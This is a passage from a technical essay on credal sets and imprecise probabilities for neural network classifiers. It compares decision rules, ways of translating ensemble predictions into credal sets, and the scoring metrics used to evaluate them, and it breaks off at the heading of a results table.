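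Troffaes (2018), *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an argument for E-admissibility that applies to this example. Tossing a fair coin to decide which class to name has an expected payoff of 0.5 under every distribution, which is better than the 0.45 from passing the image on. No random choice between options can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. In Troffaes's own example, there are six bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and E-admissibility keeps three of them. Maximality also keeps a bet that pays 2.35 for either result, and maximin selects only that bet, although a random choice between two of the others has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever side comes up.

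Another weakness of maximin for comparing classifiers is that it usually selects one option, however large the credal set is. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) also mentions the criticism that maximin is too conservative. Under E-admissibility and maximality, shrinking the credal set never leaves more options open, so the number of remaining options reflects how much the model leaves undecided.

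In the three-class example, all three rules choose a if the user has the hull and must name a class. With the core, maximin still chooses a, but b is also E-admissible and maximal because it ties with a at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A classifier that reports all remaining options would then answer "a or b". It would exclude c, whose probability is at least 0.1 below a's throughout the core.

The rules also differ on whether averages of the members matter. If passing the image on is worth 0.6, it is the best option under (0.5, 0.5), an average of the two members, but not under either member, so it is E-admissible for the convex hull but not for the two predictions alone. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013) points out that a set and its convex hull have the same lower and upper expectations, so maximality and maximin give the same answer for both sets.

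Averaging can create a dependence that no member predicts, which is one reason to leave the averages out. Suppose two networks judge whether a picture was taken at night and whether it shows an animal, and each treats the questions as independent. One gives "night" and "animal" each a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. Their average gives each a probability of 0.5 but gives "night and animal" 0.41, where independence would require 0.25. Preserving independence is the only condition on Elkin and Pettigrew's list that the hull fails, and the members alone satisfy every condition.

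### Ruling out a class

Users sometimes learn something about an image that wasn't available to the classifier, for example that the animal cannot be a wolf. They condition a single distribution on this information by removing the excluded classes and rescaling the rest to sum to one, and they condition a credal set by doing the same to every distribution in it. Ideally, conditioning the ensemble members before the translation should give the same result as conditioning the credal set after it.

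In the three-class example, ruling out c changes the members' probabilities for a to 0.778, 0.556 and 0.571. The hull gives a lower probability of 0.556 for a whether the user translates or conditions first. The core contains (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which becomes (0.5, 0.5) after conditioning, so its lower probability for a is 0.5 if the user translates first and 0.556 if the user conditions first.

The hull passes the test because conditioning a weighted average of the members gives a weighted average of the conditioned members, with different weights. Ordinary averaging fails because the weights change. Averaging the three members and then ruling out c gives a probability of 0.640 for a, while ruling out c in each member and then averaging gives 0.635.

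Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove a more general form of the hull's property, called external Bayesianity, which covers any update that multiplies each member's class probabilities by the same set of factors and rescales them. Such updates occur when class frequencies differ between training and use. If b becomes twice as common relative to the other classes, the lower probability of a falls to 0.308 with the hull and to 0.286 with the core. According to Elkin and Pettigrew, no rule that returns a single distribution can be externally Bayesian and also keep every event's probability within the members' range. In *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend the positive results to other kinds of updating, including one form of Jeffrey conditioning, which handles evidence that changes an event's probability without making it certain.

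Conditioning the members before translating them can lose a constraint that translating first would keep. If the user rules out wolf in the four-animal example, the members become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for cat, dog and fox. If the user translates first and then conditions the four-class core, dog and fox always have equal probabilities. If the user conditions first, the new core contains (0.5, 0.5, 0), where they differ. However, conditioning first always gives the hull's exact bounds on every event, so it is the better order for a user who needs only those bounds.

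The clipped belief function can be further off. In the example where every member gives d a probability of 0.4, suppose the user learns that the class is a or d. The probability of d is then at least 0.571 under every member and throughout the core, but the clipped set allows 0.4.

A member that gives the observed event zero probability can't be conditioned on that event, so the usual definition leaves it out. If the user learns that the animal is a cat or a wolf, the member that split its probability between dog and fox is dropped, and the remaining set contains only the distribution that gives cat and wolf 0.5 each. The set is narrow only because it excludes a member that was completely wrong.

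### The loss of weights

None of the four translations records how many members made each prediction. If 99 of 100 posterior samples predict (0.9, 0.1) and one predicts (0.1, 0.9), all four allow class 1 any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, just as they would for an even split.

A Bayesian can reasonably call this loss fatal. If the samples represent the posterior, their proportions are what the model has learned about which prediction is right. The average probability of class 1 is 0.892 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If passing the image to a person is worth 0.6, someone who maximises expected payoff should name class 1 in the first case and pass the image on in the second. With the credal set, all three options are E-admissible in both cases, and the maximin choice is always to pass the image on.

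The loss also affects learning. Suppose the two predictions start with equal weight, and ten more labelled images of the same kind arrive, nine from class 1. These labels are about 43 million (9⁸) times as probable under the first prediction as under the second, so the Bayesian average moves to almost exactly 0.9. The credal set for the next image still runs from 0.1 to 0.9, because it contains both predictions. This is a serious defect by Bradley's norm that beliefs should allow learning from evidence.

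Defenders of imprecise probability reply that the weights need a justification. Elkin and Pettigrew note that the hull can represent doubt about the correct weights, since it contains the result of every possible weighting. On this view, the translation leaves the weights open rather than making them equal. Levi held that no weighted average is the uniquely rational compromise between conflicting opinions, so a group should suspend judgement among all such averages. He also distinguished consensus at the start of an inquiry from consensus as its outcome, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana build on this distinction. At the start, a group can only adopt what its members already share. A single distribution should result from the inquiry, and a group that averages its opinions beforehand has settled the conflict by bargaining.

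Bayesian weights also depend on the prior. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* reports the common criticism that the choice of prior strongly influences the predictions, although nobody has a reliable way to choose one for a large network.

Another reply applies especially to ensembles. If someone copies one of two disagreeing networks 98 times, the average prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.892, although the copies add no information, while the credal set stays the same. Bradley's third norm excludes this kind of irrelevant difference in presentation. Networks that reach the same prediction from different starting weights are not exact copies, but their number may still depend more on the training algorithm than on the image.

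The strength of the Bayesian objection therefore depends on where the counts come from. If they come from a small model with an accurate posterior and a defensible prior, discarding the weights loses most of the information in the model, and the credal set is a poor substitute. Losing the counts matters much less for five networks with different random starts, because those counts are weak evidence.

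Without weights, extreme members also have too much influence. Elkin and Pettigrew use the example of a colleague who insists that 2 + 2 is not 4, whose opinion enters the set on the same terms as everyone else's. An expert who knows the pooling rule could deliberately submit an extreme probability and stretch the group's range to something like 0.01 to 0.99. One failed training run can widen an ensemble's range in the same way.

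Both problems become smaller if the user keeps the likelihoods or counts with the set. A threshold on relative likelihood would remove the second prediction after the ten labels. Trimming whole members also recovers some information about the weights. Dropping the 2% of samples furthest from the average reduces the 99-to-1 set to a single point but leaves the even split unchanged, so reporting the set at two or three levels of trimming would distinguish the two cases.

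### What an ensemble's disagreement means

Manchingal and colleagues write that individual predictions "can be interpreted as subjective pieces of evidence" about the true class, and Manchingal repeats this in the thesis. If the predictions were independent pieces of evidence, the translation would combine them wrongly. Suppose five networks each give class 1 of two classes a probability of 0.7. If each network had independent information and the classes were equally likely beforehand, the combined probability would be 0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 0.986. The translation returns 0.7, because when all the networks give the same probability vector, it returns that vector.

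For an ordinary ensemble, 0.7 is the right answer because all the networks saw the same training data and the same image. Stewart and Ojea Quintana describe the same distinction in research on pooling, where multiplying opinions suits people with private information and other rules suit people who share their information. If one network used a camera and another used radar, their agreement should count for more than either prediction alone, so returning the shared vector would be a mistake.

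Networks that share all their data resemble what philosophers call epistemic peers, people with the same evidence and the same ability who still disagree. In a David Christensen example that Elkin and Pettigrew quote, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets 43 dollars while the other gets 45. They learn nothing new about the bill from the disagreement, but they do learn that at least one of them has made a mistake, so each should become less confident.

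Disagreement between networks need not indicate a mistake. Unlike the bill, which has one correct answer, a large network has many weight settings that fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on new images. Philosophers disagree about whether the same evidence can justify more than one opinion. If it can, disagreement between the networks shows that the training data and the network's design leave the prediction open. The disagreement is then evidence about how well the data determine the answer, and only indirectly about the class.

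Agreement among ensemble members is much weaker evidence of low uncertainty than disagreement is of high uncertainty. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* notes that ordinary ensemble members tend to cluster around the best-fitting model, and cites earlier work finding that training reduces diversity unless something explicitly encourages it. Five networks can therefore agree on the class of an image that other, equally plausible models would classify differently.

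The spread of an ensemble is harder to defend as a belief. A Bayesian prior is meant to express what someone thinks before seeing the data, but engineers choose the distribution of starting weights so that training works well. Changing that distribution can change the credal sets even though nobody has learned anything about the images. On the sensitivity reading, the set only has to contain the true distribution, but ordinary ensembles often fail this test too, as the coverage figures on CIFAR-10 and ChaosNLI showed.

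The most defensible interpretation is Levi's idea of consensus as shared agreement. A lower probability of 0.7 for "a or b" then means that every network in the ensemble gave the event a probability of at least 0.7. This describes the results of one training procedure, and it is true whether or not networks have beliefs. It is a reason to expect a or b only if the procedure has been reliable on similar images, and checking that requires labelled data.

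### The tests side by side

The hull passes every test except the one on weights, but it can only be formed when the model supplies separate members, not when it outputs beliefs or intervals directly. When members are available, the safest practice is to store them, do any merging or conditioning on them, and calculate the event bounds last. The numbers in the table come from the examples above.

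| Property | Hull | Core | Interval set | Clipped belief function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single vector maps to itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every member stays inside | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: d moves from 0.4 to 0.308 |
| A new member never removes a distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the old and new sets can be disjoint |
| Merging classes before or after gives the same result | Yes | Yes for each event, no for the whole set | No: "cat or dog" ranges from 0 to 1 | No: "cat or dog" ranges from 0.17 to 0.83 |
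| Shared comparisons survive (a leads b by at least 0.1) | Yes | No: the lead can be 0 | No: the lead can be 0 | No: the lead can be 0 |
| Conditioning before or after gives the same result (lower bound on a is 0.556 without c) | Yes | No: 0.5 if translated first | No: 0.5 if translated first | No: 0.5 if translated first |
| The weights of the members survive | No | No | No | No |

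## Scoring different models on the common representation

Once every classifier's prediction is a credal set, one formula can score them all. Manchingal and colleagues add a distance and a size penalty for each test image:

score = D + λ · NS.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class to the nearest vertex of the credal set. NS is the set's non-specificity, the average logarithm of set size under its mass function. The user chooses the weight λ. A model's score is the average over the test images, and lower is better. A single probability vector has a non-specificity of zero, so an ordinary network's score is its average D.

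### The distance depends on the best member

As noted earlier, the divergence from a true class t to a prediction p is −ln p(t), and the nearest vertex is the one that gives t the highest probability. Therefore

D = −ln U(t),

where U(t) is the upper probability of the true class. For an ensemble, U(t) is the highest probability that any member gave the true class.

The convex hull, the core and the interval set all have the same U(t), so the choice between them doesn't change the distance. Clipping negative masses can change it. In the earlier example where every member gave class d a probability of 0.4, clipping and rescaling lower d's upper probability from 0.4 to 0.308, which raises the distance from 0.92 to 1.18 when d is the true class.

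The distance uses the member that turns out best once the label is known, which nobody can identify beforehand. Ensemble A from the first section has two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), while both members of ensemble B predict (0.5, 0.5). Whichever class is true, one member of A gives it a probability of 0.9, so A's distance is 0.105, compared with 0.693 for B. A's non-specificity is 0.8 · ln 2 = 0.555, so A has the better score at every weight below 1.06. This holds even if the label is as random as a coin toss, when both members of B are exactly right and both members of A are badly wrong.

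### Eight kinds of classifier on three datasets

Manchingal and colleagues compared eight kinds of classifier on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all built on the ResNet50 architecture. Five appeared above: an ordinary network, a Bayesian network, an ensemble, an evidential network and the group's own random-set network. The sixth, an interval network, outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. The seventh, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), is a single network that detects unfamiliar inputs from its internal features but outputs an ordinary probability vector. The eighth, E-CNN, outputs a mass for every non-empty set of classes. There are 1,023 such sets for ten classes and far more for 100, so it could not run on CIFAR-100. For the Bayesian network and the ensemble, the comparison also includes the average of the members' predictions.

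The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The added vacuous row is for a rule that ignores the image and always returns the set of all probability vectors.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Distance | Non-specificity | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, set | 93.77% | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.069 | 0.415 |
| Interval network | 88.36% | 0.058 | 0.596 | 0.117 | 0.654 |
| Ensemble, average | 93.77% | 0.195 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
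| Evidential, set | 59.13% | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.229 | 2.270 |
| Vacuous set | none | 0 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 2.303 |
| Bayesian, set | 89.24% | 0.243 | 0.166 | 0.259 | 0.409 |
| DDU | 91.34% | 0.309 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| E-CNN | 83.5% | 0.193 | 1.609 | 0.354 | 1.802 |
| Random-set network | 92.99% | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.399 | 0.407 |
| Bayesian, average | 89.24% | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Ordinary network | 90.25% | 0.481 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.481 |

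On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's set scores 0.031 + 0.385λ, where λ is the weight, and its average scores 0.195 for any λ. Averaging scores better once λ exceeds about 0.43. This threshold is 0.27 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. For the Bayesian network, it is 1.07 on CIFAR-10, 0.15 on MNIST and 0.63 on CIFAR-100. At λ = 1, averaging scores better in every case except the Bayesian network on CIFAR-10.

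In the full ranking by Manchingal and colleagues, the ensemble's average comes first at every weight from 0.5 upwards, which is awkward for a metric meant to assess predictions without averaging them. The paper's main ranking leaves out all the single-vector predictions. Manchingal and colleagues say this shows the effect of the weight more clearly.

At a weight of 1, the set scores better than the average on images that the ensemble misclassified (2.055 against 2.378) and worse on images it classified correctly (0.306 against 0.050). Fewer than 7% of the images are misclassified, so the average scores better overall.

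Among the models that output sets, the random-set network ranks first at a weight of 1, narrowly ahead of the Bayesian network and the ensemble. These differences are too small to mean much, because scores vary so widely between images that each average has a standard error of about 0.01 to 0.02, even with 10,000 test images. The ensemble also has fewer samples, which affects both parts of its score.

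The random-set network's first place also conflicts with the stated aim of the metric. Manchingal and colleagues write that an ideal model has low non-specificity when it is right and high non-specificity when it is wrong. The ensemble fits this description, with 0.306 on correctly classified images and 1.566 on misclassified ones. The random-set network has 0.004 and 0.076, so its sets are almost single points even when it is wrong. Its average distance on misclassified images is 5.56, which corresponds to an upper probability of about 0.4% for the true class. The formula doesn't reflect the stated aim because it adds non-specificity with the same sign for every image, so a wider set on a mistake improves the score only if it also reaches closer to the true class.

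### What total ignorance scores

The vacuous set contains the true class's corner of the simplex, so its distance to that corner is always zero. With K classes its non-specificity is ln K, so its score is λ · ln K. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.1, the score is 0.230. A rule that always predicts this set, without using the image, therefore ranks fifth out of eleven, ahead of the Bayesian network, the random-set network and the ordinary network.

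At a weight of 0.1, the evidential network (59% accuracy) scores 0.229 and ranks above the Bayesian network (89% accuracy), which scores 0.259. This happens because the evidential network's sets are almost vacuous, so it gets almost exactly the score for total ignorance.

The effect is stronger with more classes. On CIFAR-100, at a weight of 0.1, the vacuous rule scores 0.461, while the ensemble's average, which is 74% accurate, scores 1.062. The vacuous rule scores better than the ensemble's average at weights up to 0.23, better than the random-set network up to 0.38, and better than the ordinary network up to 0.50. The evidential network, which is 46% accurate, comes second at a weight of 0.1, just behind the ensemble's set.

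The uniform distribution, which gives every class probability 1/K, has a distance of ln K, equal to the vacuous set's score at a weight of 1. At any lower weight, the vacuous set scores better than the uniform distribution. Comparisons that use a low weight should therefore include the vacuous rule as a baseline, because a model that cannot beat it has not shown that it learned anything.

A problem with two classes shows how far the score departs from rewarding honest reports. Suppose a forecaster knows that class 1 has probability p and reports an interval from l to u. The expected score is

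−p · ln u − (1 − p) · ln(1 − l) + λ · ln 2 · (u − l).

When λ is below 1/ln 2 (about 1.44), the best report is u = p/(λ ln 2) and 1 − l = (1 − p)/(λ ln 2), each capped at 1. For a coin known to be fair and λ = 1, the best report is the interval from 0.28 to 0.72, which has an expected score of 0.634, compared with 0.693 for reporting the true probability of 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the best report is total ignorance unless one class has a probability above 0.93.

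At weights of 1.44 or more, every interval has a single probability that scores better whichever class is true, so a forecaster who knows only a range gains by reporting a single probability. For example, at a weight of 1.5 the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.94, while the single probability 0.5 gets a better score of 0.69. No weight makes the score suit both kinds of forecaster, because at low weights a forecaster who knows the probability gains by reporting a range instead.

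### The case for the nearest vertex

Manchingal and colleagues considered measuring the distance to the centre of the set instead. If an ordinary network's prediction coincided with the centre of a Bayesian network's set, the two distances would be equal, and the ordinary network would score better because its non-specificity is zero. They consider this unfair because the set's boundary may lie close to the truth. Measuring to the furthest vertex would score a model by its worst prediction, which they describe as the dual of their own approach.

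If a set is scored by its furthest vertex, it can never score better than a single vector inside it, because the vector is at least as close to the truth and has no size penalty. If it is scored by its centre, it can't score better than that centre alone. Of the three options, only the nearest vertex lets a set score better than its own centre. The drawback is that the set gets full credit for containing a good distribution that nobody could have picked out in advance.

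### Who chooses the weight

The weight is meant to reflect the application. In one example, a drone photographs crops and a classifier labels them as healthy or as having a bacterial, fungal or viral disease. The system can send unclear images to a person, so Manchingal and colleagues recommend a low weight, which penalises large sets only lightly. In the other, a self-driving car detects a shadow on the road and must decide whether to stop. The car can't abstain, so they recommend a high weight, which favours decisive models.

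They illustrate the choice with four models, A to D, using the CIFAR-10 figures for the Bayesian network, the ensemble, the evidential network and the random-set network respectively. The ensemble scores best at a weight of 0.1. The random-set network scores best at a weight of 2, with 0.416, against 0.575 for the Bayesian network and 0.801 for the ensemble.

Neither recommendation is well supported. At the low weight for crops, the runner-up is the evidential network, which would send nearly every image to a person and gets 41% of images wrong if it has to answer on its own. At the high weight for driving, the list of candidates omits the ensemble's average, although it scores 0.195 at every weight and is more accurate than the random-set network.

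The driving example also treats a wide set as a failure to decide, but a car can still act on a credal set. If the set allows a 40% chance that the shadow is a pedestrian, a car using the maximin rule compares the worst expected outcome of each action and brakes, because a collision is far worse than an unnecessary stop. A car relying on a narrow, confident and wrong prediction would keep going. For both applications, it would be more direct to state the losses for each action and compare the results of the models' decisions.

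### Changing the distance or the size measure

Manchingal and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the two ingredients of their score. They first replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reached about 25 in their experiments, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and cannot exceed 1. This change penalises confident mistakes much less. The ordinary network's score falls from 0.481 to 0.098, and at a weight of 0.2 the network rises from ninth place out of ten to third. At weights of 0.3 and above it is second, behind the random-set network.

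They prefer the original divergence because it separates correct from incorrect predictions more clearly. They also conclude that, among models that output sets, both divergences consistently rank the random-set network and the ensemble as the top two. Their rankings don't support this. One of the two always comes first, but with the Kullback–Leibler divergence the other doesn't come second at any of the ten weights.

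They suggest dividing the weight by 25 for the Jensen–Shannon version because the two divergences have different ranges. The weight then runs from 0 to 0.04 instead of from 0 to 1. The vacuous rule, which expresses total ignorance, would beat the ordinary network across this whole range, since even at 0.04 it scores 0.092, which is better than the network's 0.098.

The other test replaced non-specificity with the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, the measure the credal wrapper uses. At weights of 0.2 and above, all four single-vector predictions beat every set, and the random-set network fell to last place. Manchingal and colleagues reject the entropy gap because it was high for both correct and incorrect predictions, while non-specificity distinguished them.

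The figures suggest an error in the calculation. At a weight of 0.3, the random-set network scored 1.380, of which 0.398 is distance. The remaining 0.982 is the weighted entropy gap, so the average gap must have been about 3.27 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 bits for ten classes. But a non-specificity of 0.009 means that the network's sets are nearly single points, and the entropies inside such sets can differ by no more than about 0.2 bits on average. The entropy gap and the non-specificity can't have been computed from the same sets, so this test provides little evidence about which model is better.

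Manchingal and colleagues list three design choices as limitations: translating every prediction through lower probabilities, the particular distance and size measures, and adding the two together. They plan to explore other ways of combining the measures, and they want to use the metric as a loss function for training. A network could then learn to report total ignorance, a problem that now affects only the ranking of models. At a weight of 0.1 on two classes, a network gets the lowest loss by reporting total ignorance for every image whose classes are less than 93% certain.

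### Why no scoring rule makes every honest set the best report

A scoring rule for single distributions is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution it believes. The logarithmic loss −ln p(t) and the Brier score both have this property. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed a version of the Brier score for lower and upper probabilities. A year later they proved that no real-valued continuous rule for such forecasts can be strictly proper.

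A continuous rule that scores forecasts with a single number cannot be strictly proper for interval forecasts, even for one event such as rain. Suppose the rule gives each interval one penalty if it rains and another if it stays dry. If two different intervals have the same penalty for rain, call the one whose penalty for dry weather is no larger the first. A forecaster who believes the second interval then loses nothing by reporting the first. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every interval a different penalty for rain. But an interval has two free numbers, its lower and upper bound, and no continuous function can assign a different single number to every point in a two-dimensional region.

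Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a related result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, using a stronger definition of honesty. They require a truthful report to do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set. A totally ignorant forecaster's set contains every distribution, including those that make one outcome certain, so the vacuous report must score at least as well as any other report whatever the outcome. A forecaster who believes a single distribution must also do at least as well by reporting it as by giving the vacuous report. Both conditions can hold only if all reports get the same score, which makes the rule useless.

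### Is there an accuracy reason to be imprecise?

Philosophers have met the same obstacle. Accuracy-first epistemology, which James Joyce helped to found, judges the rationality of degrees of belief by how close they are to the truth. Joyce also holds that vague evidence calls for a range of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the result of Seidenfeld and colleagues to show that these two views conflict if inaccuracy is measured by a number that varies continuously and a rational person must regard every other belief state as less rational than their own.

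They find that giving up continuity doesn't help much, because the measure would have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties, for example for the interval from 0 to 1, doesn't help either. Joyce gives an imprecise belief a range of inaccuracies rather than a single number. For a classifier, this would mean reporting the distances to both the nearest and the furthest vertex, which are 0.36 and 0.92 in the three-member example when a is the true class. But many pairs of models would then have overlapping ranges and no clear winner.

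Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler instead relax the requirement about one's own beliefs. In their "mildly immodest" version, a rational person must regard their own belief state as rational but may regard others as rational too. Some measures of inaccuracy meet this condition, but their usefulness is limited. Suppose that no belief state is rational if another is more accurate whatever the truth. Suppose also that adding less accurate probabilities to a range never improves its score, that adding more accurate ones never worsens it, and that a range lying wholly closer to the truth than another always scores better. Every range then has the same inaccuracy as some precise probability inside it. For example, scoring a range by its midpoint gives the interval from 0 to 1 the same score as a precise 0.5.

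The metric of Manchingal and colleagues avoids this conclusion only because it also fails the milder condition. With two classes and any weight below 1.44, for every precise probability strictly between 0 and 1, some interval scores better whichever class is true. Anyone who judged beliefs by this metric would have to regard every such precise belief as irrational.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, draws the stronger conclusion that anyone who cares only about accuracy must reject a requirement to have imprecise beliefs, and will have trouble explaining why such beliefs are even permitted. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree that accuracy gives no reason for imprecision, but argue that the quality of the evidence does. Someone who has tossed a strange coin dozens of times and found it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it tossed.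 Assigning both people a precise probability of one half does not represent this difference, and they would get the same score on a single toss.

Accuracy measures can also make it rational to switch between a precise and an imprecise belief without new evidence. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, count this as a defect and develop an alternative on which moving arbitrarily from a precise state to an imprecise one is always irrational, while the opposite move can be rational. At low weights, a network could improve its score on the 2025 metric by widening its sets without seeing more data, which is the move they rule out.

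For classifiers, the philosophical results limit what labelled test images can show. A score that depends only on the reported set and the label will either rate some sets no better than a single vector or give some forecasters a reason to misreport. Showing that a set is the right response to scarce data requires other evidence, such as finding that the set shrinks after retraining on more data.

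### Telling the forecaster how the set will be used

Singh and colleagues trace the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster with a set of distributions may find that one report has a better expected score than another under some of them and a worse one under others, and so has no way to choose. In their remedy, the person who will act on the forecast announces in advance how they will combine the expected payoffs from the different distributions, for example by taking the average or the minimum. The forecaster then receives a fixed fee plus a share of the payoff from the decision.

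In the earlier example, a decision-maker can name either of two classes or pass the image to a person for 0.45. If the forecaster reports that class 1 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, a decision-maker who combines expected payoffs by taking their minimum passes the image on. Reporting honestly doesn't lower the forecaster's payment, but a report of 0.2 to 0.8 leads to the same decision and the same payment, so the forecaster has no incentive to be exact. Singh and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every combination rule that ranks one option above another whenever it has the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

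Another problem with a fixed weighted average is that the decision-maker acts as if the set contained only that average, so a forecaster who knows the weights can report the average alone. Singh and colleagues solve this by having the decision-maker draw the weights at random after receiving the report, so the forecaster knows only how likely the different weights are. If every weighting is possible, a misplaced corner of the set would matter under some of them, and the honest set is the only best report. The proof also requires each single distribution to have a unique best decision, which the three options above do not satisfy.

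The randomised rule removes the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't help a set score better in a comparison. To apply it to a classifier, one draws a random weighted average of the set's corners and takes its logarithmic loss. With all weightings equally likely, ensemble A has an expected loss of 0.83 whichever class is true, while the plain average (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.69. The plain average can never do worse, because the logarithmic loss is convex, so the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the individual losses.

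Eliciting an honest set and ranking models are therefore different tasks. The randomised rule suits a forecaster who already has a set of beliefs and accepts the decision-maker's way of combining them. Someone choosing between trained networks instead wants to know which will lead to better decisions. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

### Testing the set without ranking it

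Another option is to test only whether the sets could be right. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* proposes a statistical test of whether some weighted average of the set's predictions, with weights that may vary by input, is calibrated. A calibrated prediction is one where, among all inputs with the same predicted probability vector, the classes occur with the predicted frequencies. A set that always contains the true distribution meets this condition, so failing the test is evidence against the sets. The vacuous set also meets it, so the test, like coverage, should be paired with a measure of set size.

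Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead judge an uncertainty measure by how well it identifies regret, which is a predictor's excess error over the best possible predictor. Their reason is that common measures of epistemic uncertainty, such as mutual information, estimate regret.

The distance in the 2025 metric includes the randomness of the label, so it isn't the same as regret. A perfect prediction of a fair coin has a distance of 0.693 and zero regret. When two models output single vectors for the same images, the randomness adds the same amount to both distances on average, so it cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel for sets, because a wide set can avoid most of this added distance by extending towards every corner.

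### Scoring the answer

Many credal classifiers give the user a set of classes, such as all those that are E-admissible under the credal set, rather than a set of distributions. Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá proposed a score for these answers in *Evaluating Credal Classifiers by Utility-Discounted Predictive Accuracy* (2012). It starts from discounted accuracy, which is 1 divided by the number of classes in the answer if the true class is among them, and 0 otherwise.

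Discounted accuracy gives no credit for caution. If two classes are equally likely, a classifier that always answers "either" gets 0.5 every time, and one that guesses gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Their averages are equal, but the guesser's results vary, and a user who dislikes risk would rather have the steady 0.5. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore convert the discounted accuracy x into a utility with a curve that favours steadiness. Two versions are common, named after the value in percent that they give to a correct answer with two classes:

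u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x² and u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x².

| Classes in a correct answer | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.296 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.208 |

A classifier that always predicts all ten CIFAR-10 classes scores only 0.154 under u65 or 0.208 under u80, while the Bayesian network would score 0.89 by always predicting its most probable class. The choice between u65 and u80 plays a similar role to λ, but it is easier to justify because users can say how much they value a two-class prediction that contains the true class.

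The score has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the rule that turns the credal set into an answer. In the three-class example, E-admissibility gives the answer "a" with the hull and "a or b" with the core. If the true class is a, u65 gives the hull 1 and the core 0.65, and if it is b, the hull gets 0 and the core still gets 0.65. Second, the score ignores everything about the credal set except the classes that remain, so two very different sets can get the same score.

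A classifier that uses a single probability vector can hedge in the same way. The average of the three members is (0.533, 0.300, 0.167). Under u65, answering "a" has an expected utility of 0.533, answering "a or b" has 0.65 · 0.833 = 0.542, and answering with all three classes has 0.467. A classifier that maximises expected u65 with this average would therefore also answer "a or b". If only the credal classifier may answer with several classes, the comparison credits it with an advantage that comes from being allowed to hedge.

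## Whether credal sets improve uncertainty estimates in practice

Most comparisons between credal and Bayesian classifiers change the networks and the representation of uncertainty at once, so a better score could come from either. Wang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the representation by building credal sets and distributions from the same member predictions.

### Two representations of the same members

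For each input, a model produces a few probability vectors. The distribution-based representation gives each vector equal weight, and the set-based representation is the interval set that the credal wrapper uses. Both predict the class with the highest average probability across the vectors, so their accuracy is identical.

The members come from six kinds of model. The two Bayesian ones are a network with a Gaussian posterior over its weights and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each run. Each supplies ten vectors per input. The third is an ordinary ensemble of five networks. The other three are batch, masked and packed ensembles, which save computation by fitting four members into one network. Wang and colleagues trained every model ten times in each setting.

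The experiments used three uncertainty measures for each representation. For the distribution, these were mutual information, variance summed over the classes, and a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance from the members to any single probability vector. The distance between two vectors is their total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the set, the measures were non-specificity, entropy difference (the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest), and maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event.

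The members of the earlier three-class example predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Their mutual information is 0.07 bits, their summed variance 0.031 and their Wasserstein distance 0.133. Their credal set has a non-specificity of 0.36 bits, an entropy difference of 0.41 bits and a maximum mean imprecision of 0.3. These measures have no common scale, so the study compares only how well each one ranks the inputs.

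The evaluation uses 14 benchmarks. Six test abstention, where the model refuses to answer on its most uncertain inputs and accuracy on the rest should rise as it refuses more. The score is the average accuracy over all refusal rates. The other eight test detection of inputs unlike the training data. Their score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The data include CIFAR-10, SVHN house numbers, Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, photographs of ships, and tissue slides from five Dutch medical centres.

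### Small gaps in abstention, larger ones in detection

The table gives averages over the six families and ten runs. The last column is for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the others are for models trained on CIFAR-10 or ships.

| Measure | Abstention, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against Fashion-MNIST | Ships against corrupted ships | Fashion-MNIST against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
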